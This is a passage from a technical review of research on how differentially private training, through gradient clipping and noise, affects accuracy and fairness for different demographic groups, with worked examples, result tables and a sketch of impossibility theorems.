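In *Removing Disparate Impact*, Depeng Xu, Wei Du and Xintao Wu compared groups of equal size. They trained logistic regression models to predict income from the Adult data and from a Dutch census, and varied the numbers of men and women. The values of ε ranged from 2.66 to 3.99.

| Data | Men | Women | Men's accuracy loss (points) | Women's accuracy loss (points) |
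|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Adult, equal groups | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 | 24.0 |

In the first three rows, men lose about three times as much accuracy as women, although they are never the minority. In the original Dutch data, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate for men, so their larger loss also contradicts the idea that "the poor become poorer".

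The last row shows how much size can matter. Removing two-thirds of the women raised their loss fivefold, making it larger than the men's, and women's accuracy fell to 47%. Xu, Du and Wu overlook this reversal in their discussion and describe men as losing more in both datasets.

They attribute the losses to large gradients, which a group can have because it is small or its data are complex. At the end of private training on the original Adult data, the average gradient norm was 0.41 for men and 0.12 for women. However, large gradients are partly a result of the losses, since any group that a model has failed to learn will have them. After ordinary training on the same data, gradients were slightly larger for women than for men, so a developer who checked only the ordinary model would have expected women to lose more.

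Their remedy, DPSGD-F, gives each group its own clipping bound:

group's bound = S₀ × (1 + share of the group's gradients above S₀ / share of all gradients above S₀).

Suppose the starting bound S₀ is 1, and a batch has 90 examples from a larger group and 10 from a smaller one. If 30% of the larger group's gradients and 90% of the smaller group's exceed 1, the overall share is 36%. The bounds are then about 1.8 for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. The method adds noise to the counts to keep them private, and scales the noise in the gradients to the highest bound. Accuracy losses are more equal, but members of the larger group therefore get stronger privacy than members of the smaller group.

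The separate bounds reduced the losses to 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women on the original Adult data, and to 2.8 for men and 4.4 for women on the Dutch data with fewer women. Xu, Du and Wu also tried giving more weight to examples from smaller groups, which should work if group size is the only problem. On the unbalanced handwritten digits, the losses on 8 and 2 became equal, at 15 points each. The weighting made no difference on the original Adult data. On the unbalanced Dutch data it overcorrected, and men lost 14.2 points while women gained 2.5.

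Part of the benefit of separate bounds may come from clipping less. On the unbalanced digits, raising everyone's clipping bound from 1 to 5 at the same ε reduced the accuracy loss on the digit 8 from 68 points to 11. Overall accuracy was slightly higher than with separate bounds. But the losses on 8 and 2 still differed by 9.5 points, compared with 1.5 with separate bounds.

Some methods adjust a shared clipping bound during training and may set it too low for groups that still have large gradients. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum for the bound and reports higher accuracy for the class the model predicts worst.

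### Why noise upsets some predictions more than others

Gradients don't fully explain the effect of noise, because the same noise can harm one group much more than another. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, studied this using excess loss:

group's excess loss = private model's average loss on the group − ordinary model's loss on the group.

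The average is over the random noise. A group's excess loss gap is the absolute difference between its excess loss and the whole population's.

Tran and colleagues began with a simpler method than DP-SGD, which trains a model normally and then adds Gaussian noise to the finished parameters. If the loss is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the parameters, the gap for group a is approximately

½ × (noise variance) × |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|.

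H_a is the group's Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the group's average loss curves as the parameters change. H is the Hessian for the whole population. The trace, Tr, measures total curvature by adding up the diagonal entries.

Ordinary training moves the model toward the bottom of a valley in the loss, and noise then moves it a random distance away. The loss hardly changes if the valley is wide but rises quickly if it is narrow. The slope at the starting point has no effect on average, because noise is equally likely to push the model uphill or downhill, so the average change in loss depends on how sharply the valley curves.

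For example, a model might have one parameter and a noise variance of 0.1. If the curvature is 8 for one group and 2 for another, their excess losses are 0.4 and 0.1. With groups of equal size, the overall excess loss is 0.25, and both groups have a gap of 0.15. If the first group instead makes up 90% of the data, the overall excess loss is 0.37, and the gap is 0.03 for the first group and 0.27 for the second, even though noise harms the second group less. The gap alone can therefore mislead about which group is worse off.

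For logistic regression with two outcomes, one person's contribution to the trace is

2f(1 − f) × ‖x‖²,

where f is the predicted probability of one outcome and ‖x‖ is the input norm, the overall size of the person's list of features. The first part depends on how close the person is to the decision boundary, where the model switches from one prediction to the other. It is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure, so the same noise does about 25 times as much damage to the undecided case. The second part means that doubling the input norm, with f unchanged, quadruples the damage.

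This seems to conflict with Xu and Chen, whose theory predicts smaller losses for groups with stronger features. The effect depends on whether the features help predict the outcome. Suppose a person's input norm is 1 and the model gives its predicted class a probability of 90%, which makes the curvature 0.18. If features that don't affect the prediction double the norm, curvature rises to 0.72. If every feature doubles instead, the probability rises to almost 99% and curvature falls to about 0.10.

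Xu and Chen tested the effect of feature strength by adding a border around handwritten digits, which made the digits smaller without changing the number of examples. At ε = 3, accuracy fell from 97% with no border to 86% with the widest border. Smaller digits may also be harder for a model trained without privacy to classify, so privacy may not explain the whole drop.

A group's excess loss under DP-SGD has a noise part and a clipping part. The noise part is proportional to the curvature of the group's loss. The clipping part depends mainly on how much clipping weakens the updates that would help the group. Input norm affects both parts, because large inputs tend to produce high curvature and large gradients.

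Tran and colleagues found that groups with greater curvature generally had higher excess loss, and that group size "may not play a prime role". But size can still affect excess loss by influencing the properties they studied. A model mostly fits the larger group, so members of a smaller group with different patterns may be closer to the decision boundary.

Their theorem about clipping is weak evidence against an effect of size. It gives a condition that guarantees greater harm from clipping, but groups that don't meet the condition can also suffer greater harm. For a group with 10% of the data, the condition requires an average gradient more than 24 times the other group's, plus about 26 times the clipping bound. Few small groups would meet it, however badly clipping affected them.

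The proposed remedy adds two penalties to the training loss, one for unequal clipping effects and one for unequal curvature. Because second derivatives are slow to calculate, the method can use closeness to the decision boundary instead. On a bank marketing dataset, suitable penalties reduced both groups' excess loss and the gap between them. However, the method slows training and requires group labels, and Tran and colleagues leave open how to choose the strength of each penalty.

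### Restoring the direction of training

In the digit test in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, clipping appeared to cause harm mainly by changing the gradient's direction. The paper, by Maria Esipova and colleagues, also derives a condition based on angles, under which a group suffers more if clipping turns the total gradient further from that group's own gradient than from the other group's. On the Adult dataset, the limit behind Tran and colleagues' clipping theorem failed to detect that clipping harmed one group more, while Esipova and colleagues' limit closely followed the part of the harm that came from direction.

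To preserve the direction, a method can shrink all gradients by the same proportion. An existing algorithm, DPSGD-Global, multiplies every gradient by S/U, where S is the usual clipping bound and U is an upper limit that few or no gradients exceed. In the batch from the previous section, 98 examples from a larger group had gradients of 2, and 2 examples from a smaller group had gradients of 12. With S = 1 and U = 12, the totals would be:

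| Method | Larger group's total | Smaller group's total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 196 | 24 | 8 to 1 |
| Ordinary clipping | 98 | 2 | 49 to 1 |
| Equal scaling | 16.3 | 2 | 8 to 1 |

Equal scaling restores the balance by shrinking the larger group's correction, without increasing the smaller group's, and the noise is as large as before. When no gradient exceeds U, the method is mathematically equivalent to ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping bound of U and a lower learning rate. That fits the digit experiment in which a higher shared bound removed much of the harm.

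Esipova and colleagues modified DPSGD-Global in two ways to create DPSGD-Global-Adapt. DPSGD-Global discards gradients with norms above a threshold U, which often come from small groups, while DPSGD-Global-Adapt clips them to norm S. It also adjusts U during training, using a noisy count of large gradients. Unlike the methods that use separate clipping bounds or penalties, it doesn't need group labels, so developers can use it where the law restricts collecting them.

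They tested it on a classifier that guesses gender from CelebA photographs, and compared people with and without glasses. Only 12% of the photographs of men and 2% of the photographs of women showed glasses. All the private models had an ε of about 2.5, and the results are averages of five runs.

| Training | Accuracy without glasses | Accuracy with glasses | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 89.7% | 6.1 |
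| DP-SGD | 86.5% | 74.0% | 12.5 |
| Separate clipping bounds | 91.8% | 79.7% | 12.1 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | 94.2% | 84.5% | 9.7 |

The new method recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the gap remained wider than in the ordinary model. On the Adult dataset, equal scaling almost eliminated errors in direction but increased errors in size. The losses still became more equal, which supports the claim that direction matters more than size.

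How well a remedy works can depend heavily on the model and settings. With separate clipping bounds, the loss on the digit 8 in the unbalanced data was 25 points in this study, but 4 points in Xu, Du and Wu's own test. Demelius and colleagues have since retested another remedy, DPSGD-Global-Adapt.

### Noise added to people's features

Arjun Nichani and colleagues studied a setting in which group size plays no part. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, they add Gaussian noise to people's features before training and ask how well the best possible classifier could then tell the two outcomes apart in each group. They measure this with Chernoff information:

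C = −min log ∫ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u dx, with u between 0 and 1.

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of features among people with each outcome, and the integral measures how much they overlap. A higher C means less overlap. The best classifier's error rate is at most e^(−C).

The formula becomes simple if the features follow bell curves with the same variance, v, for both outcomes. If d is the distance between the two averages and n is the variance of the added noise, then

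C = d² / (8(v + n)).

The gap in separability is the difference between the two groups' values of C. Call the groups P and Q, where P has the larger distance between its averages. Nichani and colleagues prove that the gap behaves in one of three ways as noise increases:

1. It widens to a maximum and then slowly narrows, if v_Q/v_P lies between (d_Q/d_P)² and d_Q/d_P.
2. It closes completely and then reopens slightly in the other direction, if v_Q/v_P is below (d_Q/d_P)².
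3. It never widens, in all other cases.

The table gives the formula's results for their three examples, before and after adding noise with variance 1. It also gives the error rate of the best classifier that uses only the noisy features.

| Case | Group | d | v | Chernoff information | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 16.5 | 5.90 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 0.03% → 0.08% |
| 1 | Q | 3.3 | 0.30 | 4.5 → 1.0 | 0.1% → 7.4% |
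| 2 | P | 5.5 | 9.00 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 18.0% → 19.2% |
| 2 | Q | 2.4 | 0.06 | 11.5 → 0.7 | 0.0% → 12.2% |
| 3 | P | 5.5 | 0.72 | 5.2 → 2.2 | 0.1% → 1.8% |
| 3 | Q | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 20.2% → 33.4% |

In case 1, the gap in separability grows from about 1.3 to 3.9. Q is already slightly harder to predict, and the noise more than quadruples its small variance while barely changing P's variance. In case 2, Q starts as the privileged group because its outcomes form two tight clusters. Noise blurs the clusters, so the gap falls from about 11.1 to 0.3. Predictions for P also become slightly worse, so the groups become more equal but neither benefits.

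In case 3, whether the gap shrinks or grows depends on the measure. The gap in separability falls from 4.9 to 2.1, but the gap in error rates grows from 20 to 32 percentage points. Chernoff information, the measure of separability, in effect compares error rates by their ratio. P's error rate rises about thirtyfold while Q's less than doubles, so the gap in separability shrinks even though Q has far more additional errors.

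The theory assumes that each group has its own classifier, that the classifiers have enough data to be as accurate as possible, and that both outcomes are equally common in each group. Under these assumptions, a small group cannot be harmed by having too few examples, so the results don't show whether size matters in practice. In the bell-curve examples, the best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, and noise doesn't move it. A classifier trained on plenty of noisy data but used on true features would therefore lose no accuracy for either group.

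A noise variance of 1 may also provide little privacy. Under the simplest guarantee Nichani and colleagues describe, features with a norm of at most 1 need a noise variance of about 94 for an ε just below 1 and δ = 0.00001. Researchers have proved that some training methods need less noise.

For real data, Nichani and colleagues estimated separability with a neural network. On six numerical features from Adult, the gap between men and women stayed almost flat as noise increased. In an artificial test on handwritten digits, with 3s and 4s as one group and 7s and 9s as the other, the gap fell steadily. DP-SGD reduced accuracy on Adult more for men than for women, so the effect of privacy depends on where the noise is added as well as on the data.

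### How size combines with other causes

The harm that experiments have found comes mostly from how DP-SGD enforces privacy, which is why changes to clipping can reduce it. The definition of differential privacy does not itself force a model to neglect a group of several hundred people. At ε = 6, the combined limit for 500 people is 3,000, which rules out almost nothing. *Bounded Adaptive Clipping* also argues that such group limits are too weak to explain the harm. For a group of one or two people, the definition does prevent a model from learning much.

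The effects of group size and the other causes can add up. In Xu and Chen's formula, a small group has a higher limit on its loss if its patterns are weak, but can have the same limit as a larger group if its patterns are clearer. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial records that imitate real ones. Unequal group sizes and unequal complexity each caused unequal errors, and together they caused larger ones.

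The Dutch census experiment gives the clearest evidence on size, because it changed the proportions of men and women within one dataset. When the groups were equal in size, men lost more accuracy because of other differences between the groups. When there were three men for every woman, women lost more because the effect of size outweighed those differences. A developer who knows only that a group makes up 30% of the data cannot tell whether private training will reduce accuracy more for that group than for the rest. If the group makes up 0.1%, a much larger loss is likely.

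## Do well-tuned and larger private models still treat groups unequally?

Better training settings and pre-training on public data can make private models much more accurate, which often narrows the gaps between groups. The extra gap from private training disappears in some tests but remains in others even after researchers try more than a hundred settings, especially when one group has very few training examples.

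### Settings meant for ordinary training

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs. Many early fairness studies tuned these settings for an ordinary model, then added clipping and noise and changed little else. Those settings can work poorly for private training. For example, extra epochs may help an ordinary model, but at a fixed ε they require DP-SGD to add more noise at every step.

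Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, compared an ordinary model, a private model that reused the ordinary model's settings, and a private model with its own settings. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random person with the positive outcome above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Each gap in the table is the largest between any two combinations of race and sex. The two ACS datasets contain US Census survey records from California.

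| Dataset | AUC: ordinary / reused / retuned | AUC gap | Statistical disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS employment | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.34 / 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.53 / 0.32 |
| ACS income | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.25 / 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.42 / 0.61 / 0.26 |
| LSAC | 0.83 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.31 / 0.20 / 0.17 |
| Adult | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.24 |
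| Compas | 0.69 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.12 / 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.33 / 0.37 |

Even at ε = 5, the retuned models were more accurate than models trained with reused settings at a much looser ε = 27. The retuned models also had lower statistical disparity than the ordinary models on all five datasets. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise stop a network from fitting the majority too closely, but they did not test this.

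The results for the AUC gap are less favourable. After retuning, the private model's AUC gap was still wider than the ordinary model's on Adult and LSAC, although the paper concludes that privacy does not seem to worsen bias on Adult. Demelius and colleagues re-analysed the table and found that reused settings had significantly widened the AUC gap on two datasets, ACS income and Adult. Retuning removed the effect only on ACS income.

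Some of the groups are also very small. The ACS employment test data include one Alaska Native woman and 15 women in a category for other American Indian tribes. On Adult, the retuned model's equalized odds gap was exactly 0.80 in all ten runs, probably because the gap depended on a few people.

### Starting from a public model

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind and Stanford, used much larger models. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, they trained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million public photographs, then fine-tuned it on chest X-rays with DP-SGD. They also used very large batches, tuned the noise multiplier, and averaged the model's parameters over many steps.

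| Dataset | X-rays | AUC without privacy | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.863 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 0.811 | 0.795 | 0.764 |

Berrada and colleagues grouped patients by age, sex and race and measured how far each group's AUC fell below the whole population's. Over 20 runs on MIMIC-CXR at ε = 8, the average difference between the private and ordinary models' gaps was close to zero whatever the group's size, though results for small groups varied more. They report the same pattern on CheXpert and at smaller values of ε.

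Pre-training probably helps small groups because the model already recognises edges, shapes and textures, so it needs fewer corrections from the private examples. It helped here even though X-rays look very different from the public photographs.

The privacy guarantee covers the X-rays but not the photographs, and it is fairly loose. Berrada and colleagues note that at ε = 8 it offers almost no protection against an attacker who has narrowed a person's data down to two possibilities. An attacker facing more than 18 equally likely possibilities, however, can't pick the right one more than half the time. They also warn that a group may need some minimum size to avoid extra harm.

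In a summary with the same title, co-author Shen (2023) reports that private models trained from scratch also had similar gaps to ordinary models "at the same accuracy". That condition matters because privacy can lower accuracy. Suppose the best ordinary model is 95% accurate with a 3-point gap, and the private model is 85% accurate with a 10-point gap. An ordinary model that stopped training early, at 85% accuracy, might also have a 10-point gap. The wider gap would then come with lower accuracy in general, but using privacy would still have made the smaller group worse off.

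### A test across hundreds of settings

Demelius and colleagues tested whether tuning is enough without pre-training. They trained small networks on six datasets at ε = 5 and varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). Combined with three clipping bounds, these choices gave 384 settings for private training. For the image datasets and ACSEmployment, they tried a random sample of 150.

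The table leaves out LSAC, where private training did not significantly change the accuracy gap between men and women, and retuning narrowed it. In the "reused" models, only the clipping bound was chosen for private training.

| Dataset | Smaller group | Accuracy (%): ordinary / reused / retuned | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women, 32% | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 |
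| Compas | Women, 18% | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 |
| ACSEmployment | People with vision difficulty, 2% | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 |
| CelebA | People with glasses, 7% | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 |
| MNIST | Digit 8, 0.9% | 97.8 / 89.8 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 |

With reused settings, private training significantly widened the gap on four of the six datasets (Adult, Compas, CelebA and MNIST), by amounts ranging from 0.7 points on Adult to 25 on MNIST. Retuning raised overall accuracy on every dataset but narrowed the gap only on Adult, LSAC and Compas. Compas was the only dataset where retuning removed all of the gap that privacy had added.

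Retuning worked so well on Compas because the model with reused settings had hardly learned anything. About 61% of the women and 50% of the men in the data were not re-arrested, so predicting no re-arrest for everyone would give an 11-point accuracy gap, almost exactly what Demelius and colleagues measured.

Retuning narrowed the accuracy gap on the three datasets where the smaller group makes up at least 18% of the data, but on none of the three where it makes up 7% or less. This fits the evidence that DP-SGD has difficulty learning very small groups. However, six datasets are too few to establish that group size explains the difference, and the three with the smallest groups also include both image tasks and were tuned less thoroughly.

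On several datasets, settings with higher accuracy also tended to have smaller gaps between groups, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy often gets some fairness as well. Demelius and colleagues conclude that tuning for both would add little. Choosing a better clipping bound alone did not reliably help. Reusing settings from ordinary training was also unpredictable, since some that had worked well there gave poor accuracy and wide gaps once the noise was added.

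The new study also retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which scales gradients together to preserve the direction of training. After tuning, it reduced the accuracy gap from 36 to 26 points on MNIST and from 9.3 to 8.0 on CelebA, but did not significantly narrow it on the other four datasets. Ordinary DP-SGD had a 9-point gap on CelebA in the new study, compared with 12.5 in the original test of Global-Adapt. The new study used a looser ε, but the original may also have used poor settings for ordinary DP-SGD. Global-Adapt seldom made results worse, so it remains a reasonable option.

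### When measures disagree

A private model can look less fair than an ordinary one on one measure but not on another. On LSAC, private training with reused settings widened only the gap in AUC-PR, a score that depends on how many positive predictions are correct and how many positive cases the model finds. On ACSEmployment, it widened the gaps in both AUC scores and in equalized odds, but not in accuracy.

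A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. Suppose 20 of 100 people in one group have jobs, and the model predicts "no job" for all 100, which makes it 80% accurate. In another group, 50 of 100 people have jobs, and the model correctly identifies 40 of the 50 workers and 40 of the 50 others, so it is also 80% accurate. The accuracy gap is zero, but the model identifies none of the workers in the first group and 80% of those in the second.

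The Compas model with reused settings showed the opposite pattern. Its accuracy gap more than doubled, while the difference between men's and women's rates of predicted re-arrest fell from 26 points to 5. Judged by statistical disparity alone, privacy would seem to have made the model much fairer.

Whether private training makes a model less fair can depend on how the developer selects the model. On the Adult dataset, private training significantly increased statistical disparity when the settings came from the non-private model with the highest accuracy, but not when they came from the one with the highest AUC.

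Across all measures and datasets, private training with reused settings significantly worsened fairness in 29 of 65 comparisons, and retuning significantly improved it in 18. Each comparison uses only five runs per model, and Demelius and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. If privacy had no effect, about three comparisons would look significantly worse by chance, so chance could explain any single result but not the overall pattern.

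### What tuning reveals

Tuning uses the private data, so it can leak information. Suppose one setting performs best only because one patient's unusual record is in the data. Publishing that setting then reveals something about the patient.

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues included the privacy loss from tuning in their budget. They trained each candidate at ε = 5 on five different splits of the data. Each record appeared in four of the five training sets, which adds up to an ε of 20. They estimated another 2 for the random search and 5 for the final model, for a total of 27. Demelius and colleagues report only the ε of 5 for a single training run. If a developer released all 384 models trained at that level, adding up their budgets would give an ε of 1,920.

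Private search methods reduce the privacy lost in tuning by trying a random number of settings and releasing only the best model. Demelius and colleagues also cite attacks that recovered almost no information from tuning under realistic conditions. They expect a private search to produce similar fairness results, because private models with similar accuracy usually had similar gaps between groups.

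Reusing an ordinary model's settings doesn't avoid the problem, because the search that produced them used the private data without noise. There is therefore no formal limit on what the settings reveal.

### Why very strong noise can shrink the gap

Accuracy gaps can widen and then narrow as ε falls and noise increases. In *Privacy at a Price*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) found this pattern on Adult and a bank marketing dataset, both when they randomised a finished model's predictions and when they used DP-SGD. They also found it on handwritten digits with DP-SGD.

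To see why, suppose a model classifies everyone correctly but gives the correct answer a score of 0.95 for people in group A and only 0.65 for people in group B. A standard private method then chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^(ε × score / 2).

| ε | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 100% | 95.3% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 81.8% | 17.1 |
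| 5 | 90.5% | 67.9% | 22.5 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 53.7% | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 50.4% | 0.7 |

The model's predictions for group B are less certain, so they change first, and its predictions for group A follow as the noise grows. At ε = 0.1 the groups are nearly equal because the model does no better than chance on either.

Yang and colleagues argue that stronger privacy can sometimes be the better choice. When they randomised predictions on the bank data, accuracy was about 82% where the gap between groups was widest, and it stayed above 80% as more noise narrowed the gap. But the task was to predict which customers would open a deposit account, and if few did, a model could reach 80% accuracy by predicting that none would.

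The accuracy gap also shrinks only if the noise leads to random guesses, but a model can instead fail by giving everyone the same answer. On Adult, 88% of women and 69% of men earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have zero statistical disparity but a 19-point accuracy gap, wider than the ordinary model's 11 points.

The ε at which harm begins also depends on the settings. On Adult, the gap began to widen when ε fell to about 1 with a clipping bound of 10, but not until ε fell to about 0.1 with a bound of 1. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller noise, but a lower bound also shrinks large gradients, so it may work partly like a lower learning rate.

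### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a small group barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead looks for the parameters θ that give

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss for group g. In other words, it concentrates on whichever group the model currently serves worst. The method needs group labels during training, but not when the model makes predictions.

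*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje and colleagues, 2022) combined Group DRO with DP-SGD on five datasets. The clearest result came from a CelebA model that classified hair as blond or not. The groups were combinations of gender and hair colour, and the smallest was blond men, with 1,387 of about 163,000 photographs. The gap is between the best- and worst-served groups.

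| Training | Privacy | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.4% | 55.6 |
| Ordinary | ε = 0.99 | 93.2% | 77.0 |
| Group DRO | None | 95.3% | 51.4 |
| Group DRO | ε = 0.99 | 87.3% | 5.6 |

These figures imply that accuracy rose substantially for the worst-served group. The ordinary model without privacy had an accuracy gap of 55.6 points, so its accuracy for that group was at most 44%. Private Group DRO was at least 82% accurate in every group, but its overall accuracy was 8 points lower.

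Hansen and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too exactly. A large network can fit nearly every training example, including those from the smallest group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO has no group with a high loss to prioritise. Noise prevents this. Earlier research had found that Group DRO works well only with strong regularisation, but Hansen and colleagues used very little in their non-private version. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that private Group DRO is fairer than a well-regularised version without privacy.

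They report that strict privacy made Group DRO fairer on four of the five datasets, but the other improvements are weaker. In classifying blog posts by topic, the gap fell from 0.078 to 0.077, a change much smaller than the variation between runs. For American product reviews, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, dropped from 0.90 to 0.34. If that score averages the two classes, a model that gave every review the same label would get 0.33. The exception was a model that predicted share price volatility from recordings of earnings calls. Its gap in squared error widened from 0.22 to 0.42. It was the only model without public pre-training, and its training data included only 42 recordings of women.

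The ordinary CelebA model was also pre-trained on public data, yet privacy widened its gap by 19 points even at ε = 9.5, in contrast to the X-ray results at ε = 8. Blond men made up less than 1% of the photographs, and Hansen and colleagues used a fixed clipping bound, so pre-training may not be enough when a group is very small or the training settings are poorly chosen.

Two later papers pursue the same goal. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (2024) begins a formal study of it, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) changes how examples are sampled and clipped during training.

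### Stereotypes in a private language model

Google's VaultGemma, trained from the start with DP-SGD at ε = 2, made it possible to study private training on a larger scale. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared it with two ordinary Google models.

One set of tests measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence or to an alternative. A score of 50 means no preference.

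| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias, stereotype needed | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, grammar enough | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma scored lower for stereotyping on four of the five tests. On the fifth, where grammar alone determines whom a pronoun refers to, all three models scored about the same.

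Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD makes it harder to memorise frequent links between groups and stereotypes. That explanation is doubtful, because differential privacy limits the influence of individual examples, and patterns in thousands of texts should survive best. VaultGemma may instead have learned less overall. It was also slightly worse at ranking a meaningful sentence above an irrelevant one, while the largest model was the best at this and the most biased. Tenorio and colleagues also cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped outputs more common.

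The improvement did not carry over consistently to the text the models wrote. VaultGemma had the smallest gap in three of four tests of how respectfully the text portrayed different groups, but in none of the four tests of positive or negative tone. In a multiple-choice test of stereotyped answers, VaultGemma's accuracy was close to the one-in-three expected from guessing, so its nearly neutral score is little evidence about its bias.

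The classification tests are the most relevant to loans and parole but the least informative. The models read a person's record as text, sometimes after a few worked examples, and predicted one of two outcomes. The outcomes were equally common in each test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On Adult, VaultGemma's accuracy ranged from 49% to 59%, and the choice of worked examples affected the gaps between racial groups more than the choice of model did. On Compas, all three models tended to give everyone the same answer, so their small gaps between groups are not evidence of fairness.

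## Can a classifier be private, fair and accurate at once?

A differentially private classifier can be accurate and approximately fair if every group has enough people in the data. Several theorems that seem to rule this out apply to exact fairness or to groups with only a few records each. Researchers have also designed methods that guarantee both privacy and a chosen level of fairness, although the guarantees weaken as the smallest group shrinks.

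### Why perfect guarantees conflict

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, concluded that privacy sometimes prevents a classifier from having exactly equal error rates for two groups, even if the training method has access to the whole population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof of a related claim and proved a stronger result. If a training method satisfies pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, and always produces fair classifiers, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same prediction.

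For a lender with 1,000 training records, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the method has some chance of producing a classifier h from the lender's records.
2. Change one record. Privacy lets the chance of producing h fall by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can't fall to zero.
3. Keep changing records until the dataset is completely different. After 1,000 changes, the chance of h is still at least e^(−1,000ε) times what it was.
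4. The method can therefore produce h from any dataset. Since it guarantees fairness every time, h must be fair in every possible population.
5. If h isn't constant, it approves someone in one group and refuses someone in the other. (If it treats two members of one group differently, any member of the other group must differ from one of them.)
6. Now imagine a population in which everyone resembles one of those two people. Classifier h approves all of one group and none of the other, even if most of the people it refuses deserve approval. It is unfair in this population, so only a constant classifier can meet the guarantee.

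Cummings and colleagues had tried to construct a similar population. But Agarwal points out that their classifier satisfies equal opportunity on that population, because it approves every deserving person in both groups.

Allowing a small chance of failure avoids the conflict. The argument shows only that an unfair classifier has some chance of appearing, and with ε = 1 and 1,000 records, that chance could be as low as 1 in 10^434. Cummings and colleagues proved that a private method can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient algorithm. Allowing only a small gap between groups doesn't avoid the conflict, because the gap in step 6 is as large as a gap can be.

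The argument also fails at step 2 if δ is positive, because changing one record can then reduce the chance of h from δ or less to zero. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, a lender can publish a noisy count whose error never exceeds 14, whereas the noise has no upper limit when δ is zero. Agarwal also suggests that the conflict might disappear if the method only had to work for realistic populations, since the population in step 6 is not realistic.

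*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2024) overstates such theorems when it cites them as showing that pure differential privacy is incompatible with any useful guarantee of fairness and accuracy. An algorithm by Jagielski and colleagues satisfies pure differential privacy for group labels and guarantees approximate fairness with, for example, 95% probability.

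A fairness requirement alone can also make a classifier useless. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that in some populations, no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than a constant one. Suppose a lender knows only which of two equally large groups each applicant belongs to, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other would repay. Approving only the first group is 90% accurate. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve both groups at the same rate, which makes accuracy 50% whatever that rate is.

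### Groups with only a few records

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, studied populations with a "long tail" of many very small subpopulations. A subpopulation might be everyone with the same combination of age, occupation and district. In their model, all members of a subpopulation share one correct label, which gives no information about the labels of other subpopulations. As the dataset grows, so does the number of rare subpopulations, so each one still has very few records.

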